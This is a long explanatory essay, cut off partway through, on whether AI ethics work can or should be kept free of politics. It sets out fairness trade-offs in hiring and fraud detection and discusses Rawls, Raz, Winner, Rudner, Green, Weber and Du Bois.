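# Can AI ethics avoid politics? The arguments and the evidence

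## What AI ethics work involves and what the dispute is about

AI ethics is the study of which uses and effects of artificial intelligence are acceptable, and the practical work of acting on the answers. "AI ethics work" covers research, review, advice and rule-setting on these questions, whether in universities, at scientific conferences or in companies. The field is young, and Ratti notes in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that it has only begun to acquire the standard training and textbooks that clinical ethics and research ethics already have.

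People in and around the field disagree about its relation to politics. Some hold that nobody can decide what counts as a harm or an injustice without making a political judgement, and that those who decide should make that judgement openly. Others hold that a firm or a research community should keep this work apart from the political opinions of the people who do it. Both camps use "political" and "neutral" in more than one sense, and often argue about several questions at once.

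### What people in AI ethics do

Much of the research compares what an AI system does, or what people use it for, with existing moral commitments, such as privacy or human rights. A researcher might show, for instance, that an automated mortgage system rejects applicants on unlawful or unfair grounds. Ratti observes that this takes little technical expertise. Other research is about how to choose the data, the training method and the resulting model so that the system reflects, in Ratti's phrase, "given ethical and/or political commitments". The word "given" leaves open who chooses those commitments, which matters to the dispute.

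AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review papers for ethical problems as well as scientific quality. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper. The programme chairs then study it, may assign extra reviewers, and use the result in the final decision. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, does not publicly label flagged papers, though an accepted paper's authors may publish its ethics review. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, written for research on language technology, help reviewers decide what to flag by defining a substantial ethical issue as "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field, and add that norms evolve. To apply this definition, a reviewer has to judge what harm is and how much of it colleagues currently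 tolerate.

Companies have their own review teams. Microsoft describes how a product team took a memory capability through the company's "Sensitive Use" review. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* also covers policies for sensitive interactions between people and AI systems, and an outside alliance of 18 universities that looks for risks. One developer's filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* sorts uses of AI into "restricted", "sensitive" and "unsupported". The developer's Office of Responsible AI defines the restricted uses and updates them periodically. In the same filing, the company promises to pause development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

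Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, and these can be politically sensitive even when the model only states facts. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model avoids the question by accurately replying that the current share is 30%, the user may still take the reply as an endorsement of 30%.

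### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a firm trains a system to rank job applicants, using past employees' records and treating managers' ratings as the measure of who did well. One hundred people apply from group A and one hundred from group B. If the firm hired them all, 50 in group A and 30 in group B would earn good ratings. The share of a group that has the outcome a system tries to predict is called the group's base rate, so the base rates here are 50% and 30%. Suppose also that the system predicts perfectly who would earn good ratings, and that the firm can interview 80 people.

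The firm could interview the 80 people who would earn good ratings, which would give group A a 50% chance of an interview and group B a 30% chance. Or it could interview 40 people from each group, which would equalise the chances. But then ten people from group A who would have earned good ratings would lose their places to ten from group B who would not. Better prediction cannot resolve this, because the predictions are already perfect. Someone has to decide whether fairness means giving the same treatment to people who would earn similar ratings, or giving the two groups equal chances.

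The figures of 50 and 30 are also open to question. If prejudice led managers to rate members of group B harshly, some or all of the gap may not reflect a difference in performance. If the gap comes from unequal schooling, the firm did not cause it, and people disagree about whether the firm has any duty to offset it. Some people would object to a machine ranking applicants at all.

Each choice corresponds to a moral position that people hold. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that the competing numerical measures of fairness reflect different understandings of it, and they cite psychological research on how those understandings vary. People from individualist cultures tend to favour equity, meaning reward in proportion to contribution, while people from collectivist cultures give more weight to equality and need, especially within their own group. Informed people disagree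 about what counts as discrimination in hiring because their values differ, so more data would not bring them all to the same answer.

### Two senses of "political"

A matter is political in the broad sense if it concerns how a society shares out rights, power, status and resources. Job interviews are a resource, so the choice between the two interview lists is broadly political, whoever makes it and whatever their reasons. A decision is political in the partisan sense if it favours a particular party, candidate or organised political camp. A reviewer who marked down applicants for volunteering on one party's campaigns would be making a partisan decision.

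Much of ethics is political in the broad sense simply because of its subject matter. Raicu and Kwan argue in *When It's About Power/Justice/Human Rights, It IS about Ethics* (2023) that applied ethics has always included the question of who should have what power and which uses of it are legitimate. They were responding to a slogan then common among critics of the technology industry, that the real issue is power and ethics is a distraction from it. In their view, the critics dislike a thin way of doing ethics that helps companies avoid regulation. This is often called ethics washing, the use of the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible while avoiding real constraint.

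The two senses are easy to tell apart in the abstract but harder in practice, because parties take sides on contested social questions. If one party favours equal interview rates for different groups and its rival opposes them, an ethics reviewer who recommends equal rates on moral grounds is being political in the broad sense and also pleasing one party. Colleagues who support the other party may well see the recommendation as partisan. Much of the friction inside companies is of this kind, and calling the recommendation political does not by itself settle whether the reviewer did anything wrong.

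### Neutrality of aim, of procedure and of effect

Political neutrality means not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Philosophers developed the idea for governments, whose citizens disagree about religion and how to live. The American political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three forms of it.

An institution has neutrality of aim if it does nothing with the intention of favouring one outlook over another. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* says that a state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good life more or less successful. This test can permit a lot. Patten imagines legislators who have no view on whether the majority's religion is true but establish its church because they expect it to strengthen the state's authority. They don't aim to promote the religion for its own sake, but most people would deny that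 the state was neutral. Aims are also hard to verify, so some philosophers would rather apply the test to the justifications that officials give in public, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains.

In Rawls's sense, an institution's way of deciding has neutrality of procedure if people can justify it without appeal to any moral values, or at most by appeal to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his own theory of justice, but not neutrality of procedure, because the theory rests on substantive moral ideas about persons and society.

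Neutrality of effect is the most demanding kind. An institution is neutral in this sense if its actions leave every outlook equally able to win and keep adherents. Rawls thought this unattainable, because any set of basic institutions makes some ways of life easier and others harder. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state will decline in a country with freedom of conscience, even if nobody there wants it to. Schools that teach children their civic rights may draw some of them away from their parents' faith, though the lessons have no such purpose. Rawls accepted such losses, often with regret, and denied that they were in themselves unjust. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, takes the same view of law and adds that a rule with a neutral aim can still raise a question of fairness. A dress code that forbids all headgear at work applies to everyone but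 mainly burdens members of minority religions who must cover their heads.

Joseph Raz, the legal and political philosopher, reached a similar conclusion by another route, which Iwasa (2010) sets out in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Raz defined being neutral between rivals as helping or hindering them to an equal degree, and doing so because the effect is equal. But "help" and "hinder" need a baseline. In Raz's example, Somalia and Ethiopia are at war, and Uruguay has no commercial or other relations with either. Uruguay could sell a commodity useful to both armies, but only one of them is short of it. If withholding the goods counts as hindering the side that lacks them, neutrality requires Uruguay to start selling. On the ordinary understanding, however, starting to sell after war had broken out would itself breach neutrality. Each answer is right relative to its own baseline,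 and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

Raz also distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. A country can be narrowly neutral in a war by treating the parties equally with respect to things they want only because they are fighting, such as weapons. Comprehensive neutrality would cover everything relevant to the conflict, including food. Raz argued that a conflict over how people should live involves the whole of life, so narrow neutrality is an inadequate response and comprehensive neutrality cannot be achieved.

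Wojciech Sadurski, a legal philosopher, objected that the baseline is less arbitrary than this because it is what each side could reasonably expect from third parties when it planned its war. Iwasa answers that reasonable expectations vary with people's starting assumptions, and also gives an arithmetical argument. Suppose two citizens want some public good in amounts of –4 and 6. A state that supplies 1 is five units from each, so it is neutral between them. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, that supply matches the third citizen's preference perfectly, and no other amount is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 would make the distances almost equal in proportion, but nobody wants that amount.

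The problem of the baseline also applies to the applicants. A hiring rule might be neutral relative to the people who applied, to the city's population, or to the applicant pool that would have existed without past discrimination, and these three standards can produce different interview lists.

Readers of Raz disagree about whether neutrality of effect can even be approximated. Iwasa takes him to deny that a state can approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. Fisher and colleagues quote his remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and build a practical programme for AI models on it. The two readings are compatible if neutrality comes in degrees but states have no agreed baseline for measuring them. Anyone who hopes to approximate neutrality would then have to choose a baseline first and defend that choice.

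It is also not obvious that principles made for governments bind companies. Fisher and colleagues hold that these principles extend to private actors such as AI developers, though they note that private companies have free speech rights. Patten says the state has reason to be neutral because citizens have a claim to a fair opportunity to live by their own values, and that this reason does not apply in the same way to individuals. A company whose models answer questions from millions of people falls somewhere between a state and an individual.

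### Three questions and the answers on offer

With the terms in place, the dispute comes apart into three questions:

- Can AI ethics work be free of contested value judgements?
- Should the people who do it try to make it so?
- Who, inside or outside a firm, should make the judgements that remain?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Fisher and colleagues think complete neutrality is impossible but still worth trying to approximate. Two people might agree that value judgements are unavoidable in hiring, yet one might want elected legislators to make them and the other might want to leave them to the firm's ethics team. A manager who tells that team to keep its politics to itself may believe only that the decision belongs to someone else, not that it is free of values.

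The inseparability view is that people cannot do AI ethics work without making political judgements about harm and justice. Raicu and Kwan's account of ethics supports it, and the data-science scholar Ben Green has argued for it at length. The view concerns politics in the broad sense, so someone who holds it can consistently condemn a reviewer who favours a political party. They can also grant that counting a system's errors takes less political judgement than deciding which errors are unjust. Most who hold the view also recommend that people state and defend these judgements openly, since they cannot avoid making them. In the hiring case, the ethics team would tell the firm which interview list it considers just, and why.

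The separation view is that AI ethics work should be separate from the political opinions of the people who do it. The view has three versions, and a team would have to do quite different things to follow each one.

*Keep values out of the analysis.* This version applies the value-free ideal to AI ethics, which holds that moral and political values should not influence how scientists assess evidence. Without recommending either list, the team would report that interview rates are 50% and 30% under one and 40% and 40% under the other, and that the second leaves out ten people with better predicted ratings.

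*Leave value choices to law or the public.* The team applies a standard of fairness but takes it from outside the firm, whether from discrimination law, a regulator, or some form of public consultation. The appeal of this approach is legitimacy. Defenders can draw on the idea of public reason, according to which rules that bind everyone need grounds that citizens in general can share.

*Leave value choices to company leadership.* The team sets out the options and their risks, and executives choose. Employees who disagree may argue their case internally, but working on ethics does not entitle them to settle a contested social question for the company.

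Only the first of these versions depends on the claim that the analysis can be free of contested values. People who hold either of the other two can accept that political judgement is unavoidable and still object to the ethics team exercising it. They disagree with the inseparability view about how much of this judgement stays with the team after the handover. A law against discrimination may not specify which measure of fairness an employer should use, and whoever prepares the options for the executives decides which harms to list and which groups to compare. People who hold the inseparability view think these choices are still political judgements. Defenders of separation can answer that the choices are small enough for professional standards or a manager's review to control.

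## Arguments that AI ethics cannot be politically neutral

The view that AI ethics is inseparable from politics rests on four arguments. Langdon Winner's is about technology in general and Richard Rudner's is about science in general, and both are older than today's AI. Ben Green addresses data scientists directly, and some recent philosophers hold that AI ethics is by its nature a study of power.

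### Technical designs that work like laws

Winner, an American political theorist, gave a 1980 essay the title *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* and answered yes. Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, quotes a later passage in which Winner likens technological innovations to acts of a legislature, because both create a framework for public order that lasts for generations. Applied to AI ethics, the argument goes like this:

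1. Laws are political because they settle, often for a long time, what people may do and who gets what.
2. Some technical designs settle questions of the same kind.
3. Anyone who judges whether such a design is acceptable is therefore judging how it settles a political question.

Winner's best-known example is the roughly 200 low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, near New York City. Robert Moses, the official who built many of the region's roads and parks from the 1920s onwards, supposedly had them built too low for buses. Poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, would then have had trouble reaching the public shore at Jones Beach, although no legislature had voted to keep them out.

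Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced this story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, where it rests on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had ordered the low bridges. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled stopping his car to measure one, finding it eleven feet high at the kerb, and guessing the motive. Joerges knew of no earlier source for the intention. He also learned that American parkways of the time already banned buses and lorries, apparently with one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Civil engineers told him that paying for taller bridges on such roads would have made little sense. Long Island also already had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads, so people could reach the beaches by other routes.

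Later measurements partly support Winner. *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (Campanella, 2017) compares the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Campanella, a historian of city planning, had always doubted the story, but he found Moses's clearances substantially lower and concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right, the Washington Post reports. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. A ban on buses explains why a builder would not bother with tall bridges, but not why Moses built lower than others under the same ban. This is still only indirect evidence of a racial motive, and Joerges notes that Moses took care to fit each bridge to its surroundings, so he may have had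 aesthetic reasons.

The argument holds without the bridge example, because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Green takes another case from the historian Peter Norton. When cars filled American streets in the 1920s, cities hired traffic engineers as disinterested experts. The engineers assumed that efficient traffic was good for everyone, so they retimed the signals to let cars flow freely. This helped to turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong. Whether or not the engineers meant any harm, they had decided whose use of the street came first.

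The word "settle" in the second premise is easier to dispute. Moses's bridges could have kept people from the beach only in combination with other barriers. He also vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, and in 1951 he named the 80-cent one-way fare as a major deterrent to low-income families. Joerges doubts that Moses managed to build the social relations he wanted into his parkways. The sociologist Steve Woolgar complained more generally that such stories take a technology's effects as given when people dispute them. A design works like a law to the extent that people cannot easily get round it or change it. A ranking system that managers routinely overrule settles very little, but if hundreds of employers screen applicants with the same product, an applicant it ranks low has few places left to apply.

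Winner also made a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular kind of society, and he thought nuclear power was incompatible with democracy. This is hard to accept as it stands, because several democracies have run nuclear plants for decades. His more modest claim is enough on its own to show that reviewing an influential hiring system is political in the broad sense, though the reviewer cannot use it to decide which verdict to reach.

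### The costs of being wrong

Values may affect the analysis of designs as well as the designs themselves. Rudner, an American philosopher of science, argued in 1953 that scientists in general make value judgements as part of their work, and not just in their private lives. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. The evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

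The same reasoning applies to a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories. Suppose a benefits office uses one to estimate the probability p that a claim is fraudulent, and investigates the claims that the system flags. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and C_FN the cost of a miss (a "false negative"), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the office flags a claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the claimant is honest with probability 1 − p. If it lets the claim through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when

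p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a fraud and investigating an honest person are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a fraud is four times as bad, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Someone who thinks investigating an honest person is four times as bad as missing a fraud should set it at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

Now suppose the office receives 1,000 claims. The system gives 700 of them a 0.05 probability of fraud, 200 a probability of 0.3 and 100 a probability of 0.7. These probabilities are accurate, so 30% of the claims rated 0.3 are fraudulent, for example. There are 165 frauds in all.

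| Threshold | Claims flagged | Frauds caught | Honest claimants flagged | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 165 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 130 | 170 | 35 |

The evidence about each claim is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 60 more frauds and puts 140 more honest people under investigation. The data don't determine whether that is a good exchange. An office that keeps 0.5 because it was the software's default is acting as if the two errors were equally bad, even if nobody there has thought about it.

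In this case the value judgement is also political in the broad sense, because false alarms harm honest claimants while misses cost taxpayers money. Someone who adjusts the spam filter on a private mailbox weighs the same two kinds of error, but is the only person affected by them. Rudner's argument therefore applies to every decision made under uncertainty, but only some of those decisions are political.

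Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on probability, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people act on the figures. He pointed out that a single hypothesis bears on many decisions with different stakes. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child and a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey may both want to know whether a polio vaccine is safe, but no single verdict suits both. In the benefits office, the developers would supply p for each claim and a minister or a legislature would choose the threshold. This division of labour appeals to anyone who wants law or the public to make the value choices.

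Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 is still accepting a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports that probability. A follower of Jeffrey can dispute this, because having a degree of confidence in something does not seem to require accepting a hypothesis about that degree. A more practical difficulty is that the system's developers have to treat many things as settled before it can produce any probability. They decide whether past "frauds" means convictions or merely clerks' suspicions, which damaged records to throw out, and whether data from five years ago still apply. Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, made this point in 2000 with studies of the chemical dioxin, in which pathologists had to classify borderline tumours in rats' livers before anyone could calculate a risk. A mistake would have harmed either public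 health or industry, depending on its direction.

Under Jeffrey's proposal, then, developers no longer make the most visible value judgement, but they still make the less visible ones. They can partly check how much those matter by training the system once on convictions and once on suspicions and comparing the results. If the probabilities barely change, the developers have kept little political influence. If the probabilities for many claimants rise from 0.1 to 0.4, the choice of label will determine who comes under suspicion at a threshold of 0.2, and whoever sets that threshold ought to know this.

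### Green's replies to three excuses

Green focuses more on what data scientists say when challenged about the effects of their work than on the logic of science, and he replies to three of their common defences. He uses "politics" broadly, as the political scientist Harold Lasswell defined it, to mean "who gets what, when, how".

Green answers those who say "I'm just an engineer" much as Winner would. One of his examples is a paper that used neural networks to classify crimes as gang-related. When critics warned that the work could harm minority communities, a senior author replied that it was basic research. At a 2019 workshop on AI for social good, computer scientists in the audience objected that nobody can know what research will lead to. Green grants that nobody can predict such effects perfectly, and he does not hold data scientists fully responsible for how others use their tools.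 But he thinks they can make well-founded predictions if they work with people from other fields. On this view, data scientists should bear more responsibility for uses that are easier to foresee. It is easy to foresee that police might use a program that labels crimes as gang-related, but much harder to foresee how people will use a faster way of sorting a list.

Green responds to people who tell him that "our job isn't to take political stances". He argues that neutrality is unachievable and that striving for it is conservative. By "conservative" he means that it preserves existing arrangements, not that it helps any party.

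Green's first answer relies on standpoint theory, developed by feminist philosophers of science, which holds that people's social position shapes what they can know and what they think to ask. He gives the example of a desert society that knows a great deal about evaporation and a tundra society that knows a great deal about ice. Sandra Harding argued that the usual methods for achieving objectivity remove individual bias but cannot detect values that shape the choice of problems, concepts and hypotheses. If everyone in a research community shares an assumption, colleagues who check one another's work will not notice it. Donna Haraway called the view from nowhere an illusion.

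The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Green draws. The two societies have asked different questions, but both may have answered them correctly, and each could check the other's results. Green says that standpoint theory does not make scientific findings arbitrary. Haraway also wanted to keep a form of objectivity, in which people with different perspectives contest each other's claims. Standpoint theory best supports a recommendation about who should take part. For example, a team whose members have never claimed benefits may not think to count the honest claimants who give up when an investigation begins.

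Green's main example of false neutrality is predictive policing, in which software uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Critics often object that police have patrolled minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so have recorded more crime there. Green thinks that even with cleaner data, predictive policing would still depend on more basic choices about which offences to forecast and how to respond. Wage theft, where employers withhold pay they legally owe, takes more money than all other kinds of theft combined, including burglary, according to an estimate he cites, yet police rarely pursue it and it does not come up in discussions of predictive policing. Sending police in response to a forecast, instead of, say, social services, is also a choice. He regards policing itself as a tool for managing inequality, so a developer who accepts the usual definitions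 of crime only seems to have stayed out of politics.

Readers can accept some of these points without accepting the others. A person who thinks well of the police can agree that forecasting burglary and ignoring wage theft is a choice about whose losses count. Green's conclusion about neutrality does not depend on his view of policing as a whole, which is a political position that many informed people reject.

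### Does inaction favour the status quo?

Green's second answer is that neutrality is conservative, because doing nothing favours the status quo. He says that resisting reform and deciding not to act both preserve existing systems, so they are no less political than trying to reform them. If existing arrangements are unjust, people who stay neutral help to keep them that way.

Neutrality often does help preserve existing arrangements, but this is a much weaker reason to criticize the person who abstains. A person can leave an arrangement in place without aiming to protect it, and Rawls thought no institution could be neutral in its effects. The criticism also depends on the existing arrangement being unjust, which is usually what is in dispute. Someone who thinks the present rules on benefit fraud are fair, for example, will not object to neutrality because it preserves them.

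Green's claim also doesn't settle what a data scientist should do. One who refuses to build a crime-forecasting system leaves policing as it was, and one who builds it without questioning its purpose changes little. Green reports that when two data scientists at AT&T declined to work on a project for ethical reasons, the company excused them and had other employees finish it. People who abstain leave the decision to somebody else. An executive with a stake in the current system will probably preserve it, but a legislature that wants reform may not. Green's claim therefore holds best inside organisations where nobody else will raise the question.

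### The perfect and the good

Green considers "we should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good" the most sophisticated of the three defences. Data scientists who offer it concede that their work has social effects and that they cannot be neutral, but they want to get on with modest improvements. Green's first objection is that the field has never worked out what it means by "social good". The label covers both projects to hold police accountable and projects to help police classify crimes, and Green thinks a movement that includes both stands for nothing.

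He also objects that small improvements can lead in different directions. He draws on the social philosopher André Gorz's distinction between reformist reforms, which make an existing system work better on its own terms, and non-reformist reforms, which are meant to change the system to fit what people need. American courts have long used cash bail, under which defendants must pay to stay out of jail until trial. One reform is to replace it with an algorithm that estimates each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested. Another is to end cash bail and pretrial detention altogether. Both would move away from the present system, but supporters of the algorithm accept that courts should detain some people before trial and want courts to choose those people better, while supporters of abolition reject pretrial detention. A more accurate algorithm would not settle that disagreement.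 The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation that had championed risk assessment for years, said in 2020 that such tools could no longer be part of its solution.

Green infers that people can evaluate small reforms only by debating what a perfect society would look like. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued against this kind of inference. We can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest of all, and we can often see that one policy is more just than another without agreeing on the ideal. Two people with very different utopias can agree that nobody should sit in jail for weeks because they cannot raise a small sum. Green could reply with his comparison to "greedy" algorithms, which always take the best immediate step and can get stuck at a result much worse than the best one available. This reply has force where an early step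 prevents later ones, for example if a court system that has just bought risk-assessment software loses interest in abolishing detention. We need evidence about courts, not only political theory, to know whether that happens.

### AI ethics as a critical theory

The remaining argument is that AI ethics is a *critical theory* because of its subject matter. The term originally referred to the work of the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno who, from the 1930s, studied how societies dominate their members and hoped to help end that domination. More broadly, it covers any study of power that aims at emancipation, including feminist and post-colonial theory.

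Some argue that AI ethics is a critical theory, meaning one that examines who has power and what limits people's freedom, and that tries to change society as well as describe it. They base this on the field's own principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 sets of these principles in 2019 and found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Defenders of the argument interpret each principle in terms of power. Transparency gives people the power to know how a system reaches decisions about them, privacy gives them the power to control who sees their information, and justice concerns institutions that let some people dominate others. Because the principles are meant to change how people build and use AI, these defenders conclude that the field is a critical theory whether or not its members call it that.

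The translation works partly because "power" has two meanings. Power *over* someone is the ability to make that person do or suffer something, and it is plainly political. Power *to* do something is an ability. Driving lessons give pupils the power to drive, but few people would call them a critical theory. Privacy and transparency are matters of power mainly in this wider sense, and even supporters concede that the link is looser for the principle of avoiding harm. The argument would be stronger if it were limited to cases in which one party has power over another, such as an employer over applicants or a benefits office over claimants. These cases make up a large part of AI ethics, but not all of it.

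Even where the argument succeeds, "emancipation" does not settle most political questions. Libertarians, social democrats and socialists all want to free people from domination, but they disagree about whether the state, employers or private wealth dominates them. An official who shares the field's concern for power could argue for strict regulation of AI companies, or against giving governments that much control over them.

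Later writers have drawn bolder conclusions. Asaro (2023), in *Politicizing Data*, argues that an ethics of individual responsibility is poorly suited to examining power or making social policy, and calls for theories based on social values and on how power works across whole systems. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, goes further and wants ethics to seek "politicisation". He thinks researchers who test AI systems for bias or fairness mostly provide a free service to the industry unless they also confront the economic interests behind those systems. His method begins with critique, in which people ask how their own ways of thinking about AI arose and who benefits from them. They make normative judgements only after that. He wants them to state these judgements loudly, support what he calls progressive regulation, and forge "progressive political alliances".

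Mühlhoff's first step would be useful to people of any politics, but it does not justify the word "progressive" in his second. Critique may reveal that a popular idea of AI serves certain companies, but it does not by itself show that a progressive remedy is better than a conservative or libertarian one. Mühlhoff also wants critics to examine their own assumptions, so his method should apply to progressive assumptions as much as to any others.

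### From value-laden to partisan

The inseparability view need not be permission for activism, although critics often interpret it that way and some supporters talk as if it were. Work can depend on values without being contested, and disagreements about it don't always follow party lines. A reviewer who blocks a chatbot because it encourages children to hurt themselves is relying on a value that no political party disputes. The right threshold for investigating benefit claims is more controversial, but members of the same party may well disagree about it.

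Bail is a good example because it is plainly political in the broad sense. In 2017 the senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, jointly proposed replacing cash bail with risk assessments. The civil rights groups that came out against the tools in 2018 were opposing an idea with support in both parties. An ethics reviewer who took either side would have taken a political position without favouring a party.

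Rudner's argument supports at most the conclusion that AI ethics involves values, and Winner's and Green's arguments support at most the conclusion that it is political in the broad sense. Showing that it is partisan would require evidence that the judgements of people in AI ethics consistently favour one political camp. This is a factual claim about who those people are and what they decide, so it could be true of one team and false of another. Critics of people in AI ethics have more reason to make this claim than the people they criticise.

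### From imperfect neutrality to taking sides

Fisher and colleagues argue that even if perfect neutrality is impossible for AI models, it does not follow that anyone should give up trying to be neutral. Referees are not perfectly impartial either, and the usual response is to train them better and review their decisions, not to let them support a team.

The comparison with referees has a weakness. A nearly impartial referee is better than a biased one, but partial neutrality in AI ethics is not always better than none. If an ethics team removes a value judgement from its reports whenever somebody complains about it, the reports will look more neutral every year, but they will increasingly reflect the views of whoever complains least, or of people whose assumptions nobody notices. Green similarly argues that political judgements hidden inside technical systems escape scrutiny and give those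 systems more legitimacy than they deserve.

This is a good reason for openness, which does not require advocacy. The developers of the fraud system could reveal their most important value choices without campaigning for any of them by publishing the table of thresholds, explaining that the cases they count as "frauds" are convictions, and adding that the system ignores fraud by employers. Someone still has to choose a threshold before the system can run, and whoever chooses it takes a position on how bad each error is. An official can do that after consulting the public, give reasons that opponents would understand, and change the threshold later. Taking sides in a stronger sense needs a further premise to justify it, such as that the existing arrangement is unjust and the people with authority over it will not act.

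Green accepts that premise for much of American criminal justice, but he calls it "wildly unrealistic" to expect all data scientists to share one political vision, and he wants open debate because they disagree. He also doesn't want engineers to decide for the public. He writes that unelected experts endanger democracy when they make core decisions about government out of public view, even if their intentions are good. He criticises even projects whose aims he supports when data scientists choose those aims alone. His remedies include community oversight of cities' algorithms and citizen councils that data scientists would have to answer to. In his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Green says the central debate is about what ethics involves and who gets to define it, not whether ethics is desirable.

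These limits are hard to reconcile with the rest of his programme. Green wants the field to adopt "a politics of social justice", whose aims he says include ending mass incarceration and widening access to healthcare and housing. He asks data scientists to check whether a project would challenge oppression or entrench it, and to ground their work in the needs and wishes of the communities it is meant to serve. Residents of a neighbourhood with many burglaries might ask for a crime-forecasting system. A data scientist should probably refuse to build it under Green's first test, but should give the residents' wishes great weight under his second.

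## Arguments for keeping political opinions out of AI ethics

If residents want software that forecasts burglaries and a data scientist refuses to build it, they disagree about policing. People who want to keep political opinions out of AI ethics ask why the data scientist's opinion should count for more than anyone else's. Most of their arguments are older than AI and come from writing about universities, social research or corporations.

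### Weber on what a lecturer may say

In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished questions about facts, logic and how institutions work from questions about what those institutions are worth and how people should act. He thought scholars could answer only the first kind as scholars, because evidence cannot rank people's ultimate values. For example, no scientist could refute the Sermon on the Mount's command not to resist evil, or prove it to someone who finds it undignified.

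Scholars can still say plenty about politics. They can tell people which means would achieve a given end, what the side effects would be, and whether a position is consistent with the values someone claims to hold. They can also confront every party with facts it finds inconvenient, which Weber considered a teacher's primary task. In the benefits office, an analyst who followed his advice could tell the minister that a threshold of 0.2 would catch 130 of the 165 frauds and put 170 honest claimants under investigation. The analyst could add that a minister who thinks missing a fraud is as bad as investigating an honest claimant cannot consistently choose 0.2, but would not say whether 170 honest claimants are too many to investigate.

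Weber also had a practical reason, the lecturer's power over the audience. Students had to attend for the sake of their careers and sit in silence while the professor spoke, and he thought it irresponsible to exploit this. At a political meeting, where opponents can answer back, he thought the same professor had a duty to take a stand.

How well this argument applies to AI ethics depends on the audience. A product manager who dislikes an ethics team's report can argue with it, appeal to a superior or, often, ignore it. Authors have less power over the reviewers who decide whether to accept their papers, so objections like those of the computer scientist Pedro Domingos to ethics review at NeurIPS have some force. Job applicants ranked by a hiring system have the least chance to answer, since many never learn that the system exists. This is a reason for whoever sets the system's rules, including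 engineers and executives, to show restraint.

The distinction between means and ends is harder to apply. Weber noted that technicians usually receive their end from someone else, but in AI ethics people often disagree about the end. A firm that asks for "the best applicants" has not said which of the two interview lists it wants. Weber also knew that a selection of facts can favor a conclusion, and he called letting the facts "speak for themselves" the most unfair way to put a political position to students. Suppose an ethics team reports that the second list displaces ten applicants with better predicted ratings, but doesn't mention that prejudiced managers may have given the ratings. The team has made a case against the second list without expressing an opinion. It could report both points, but there will always be more facts, and the team needs some idea of what matters to choose which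 to include.

Weber argues that scholars should try to keep their political opinions out of their work, even if critics are right that they can't fully succeed. Scholars also make factual mistakes, and nobody concludes that they should stop looking for the truth. Fisher and colleagues make the same point using the example of referees. But Weber's comparison is weaker for choices of emphasis, which may have no right answer to check them against.

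Brown's *For Values in Science* reports a near consensus among philosophers who study the subject that the value-free ideal is untenable, though new defences of it keep appearing. Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* concludes that the ideal is very difficult to maintain in its traditional form. Neither conclusion rules out the more modest advice to tell people what follows from their own values before telling them yours.

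### Du Bois on science in a democracy

W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights leader, wanted scientists to contribute to social reform, and thought they would do it best by aiming at truth rather than reform. Bright (2017) reconstructs his reasoning in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*. In an 1898 essay on the study of black Americans, Du Bois distinguished the immediate aim of science from its mediate aim. The immediate aim, which should guide scientists' daily work, is to find the truth. The mediate aim is the reason a society pays for science, which for Du Bois was to help a democracy make good policy.

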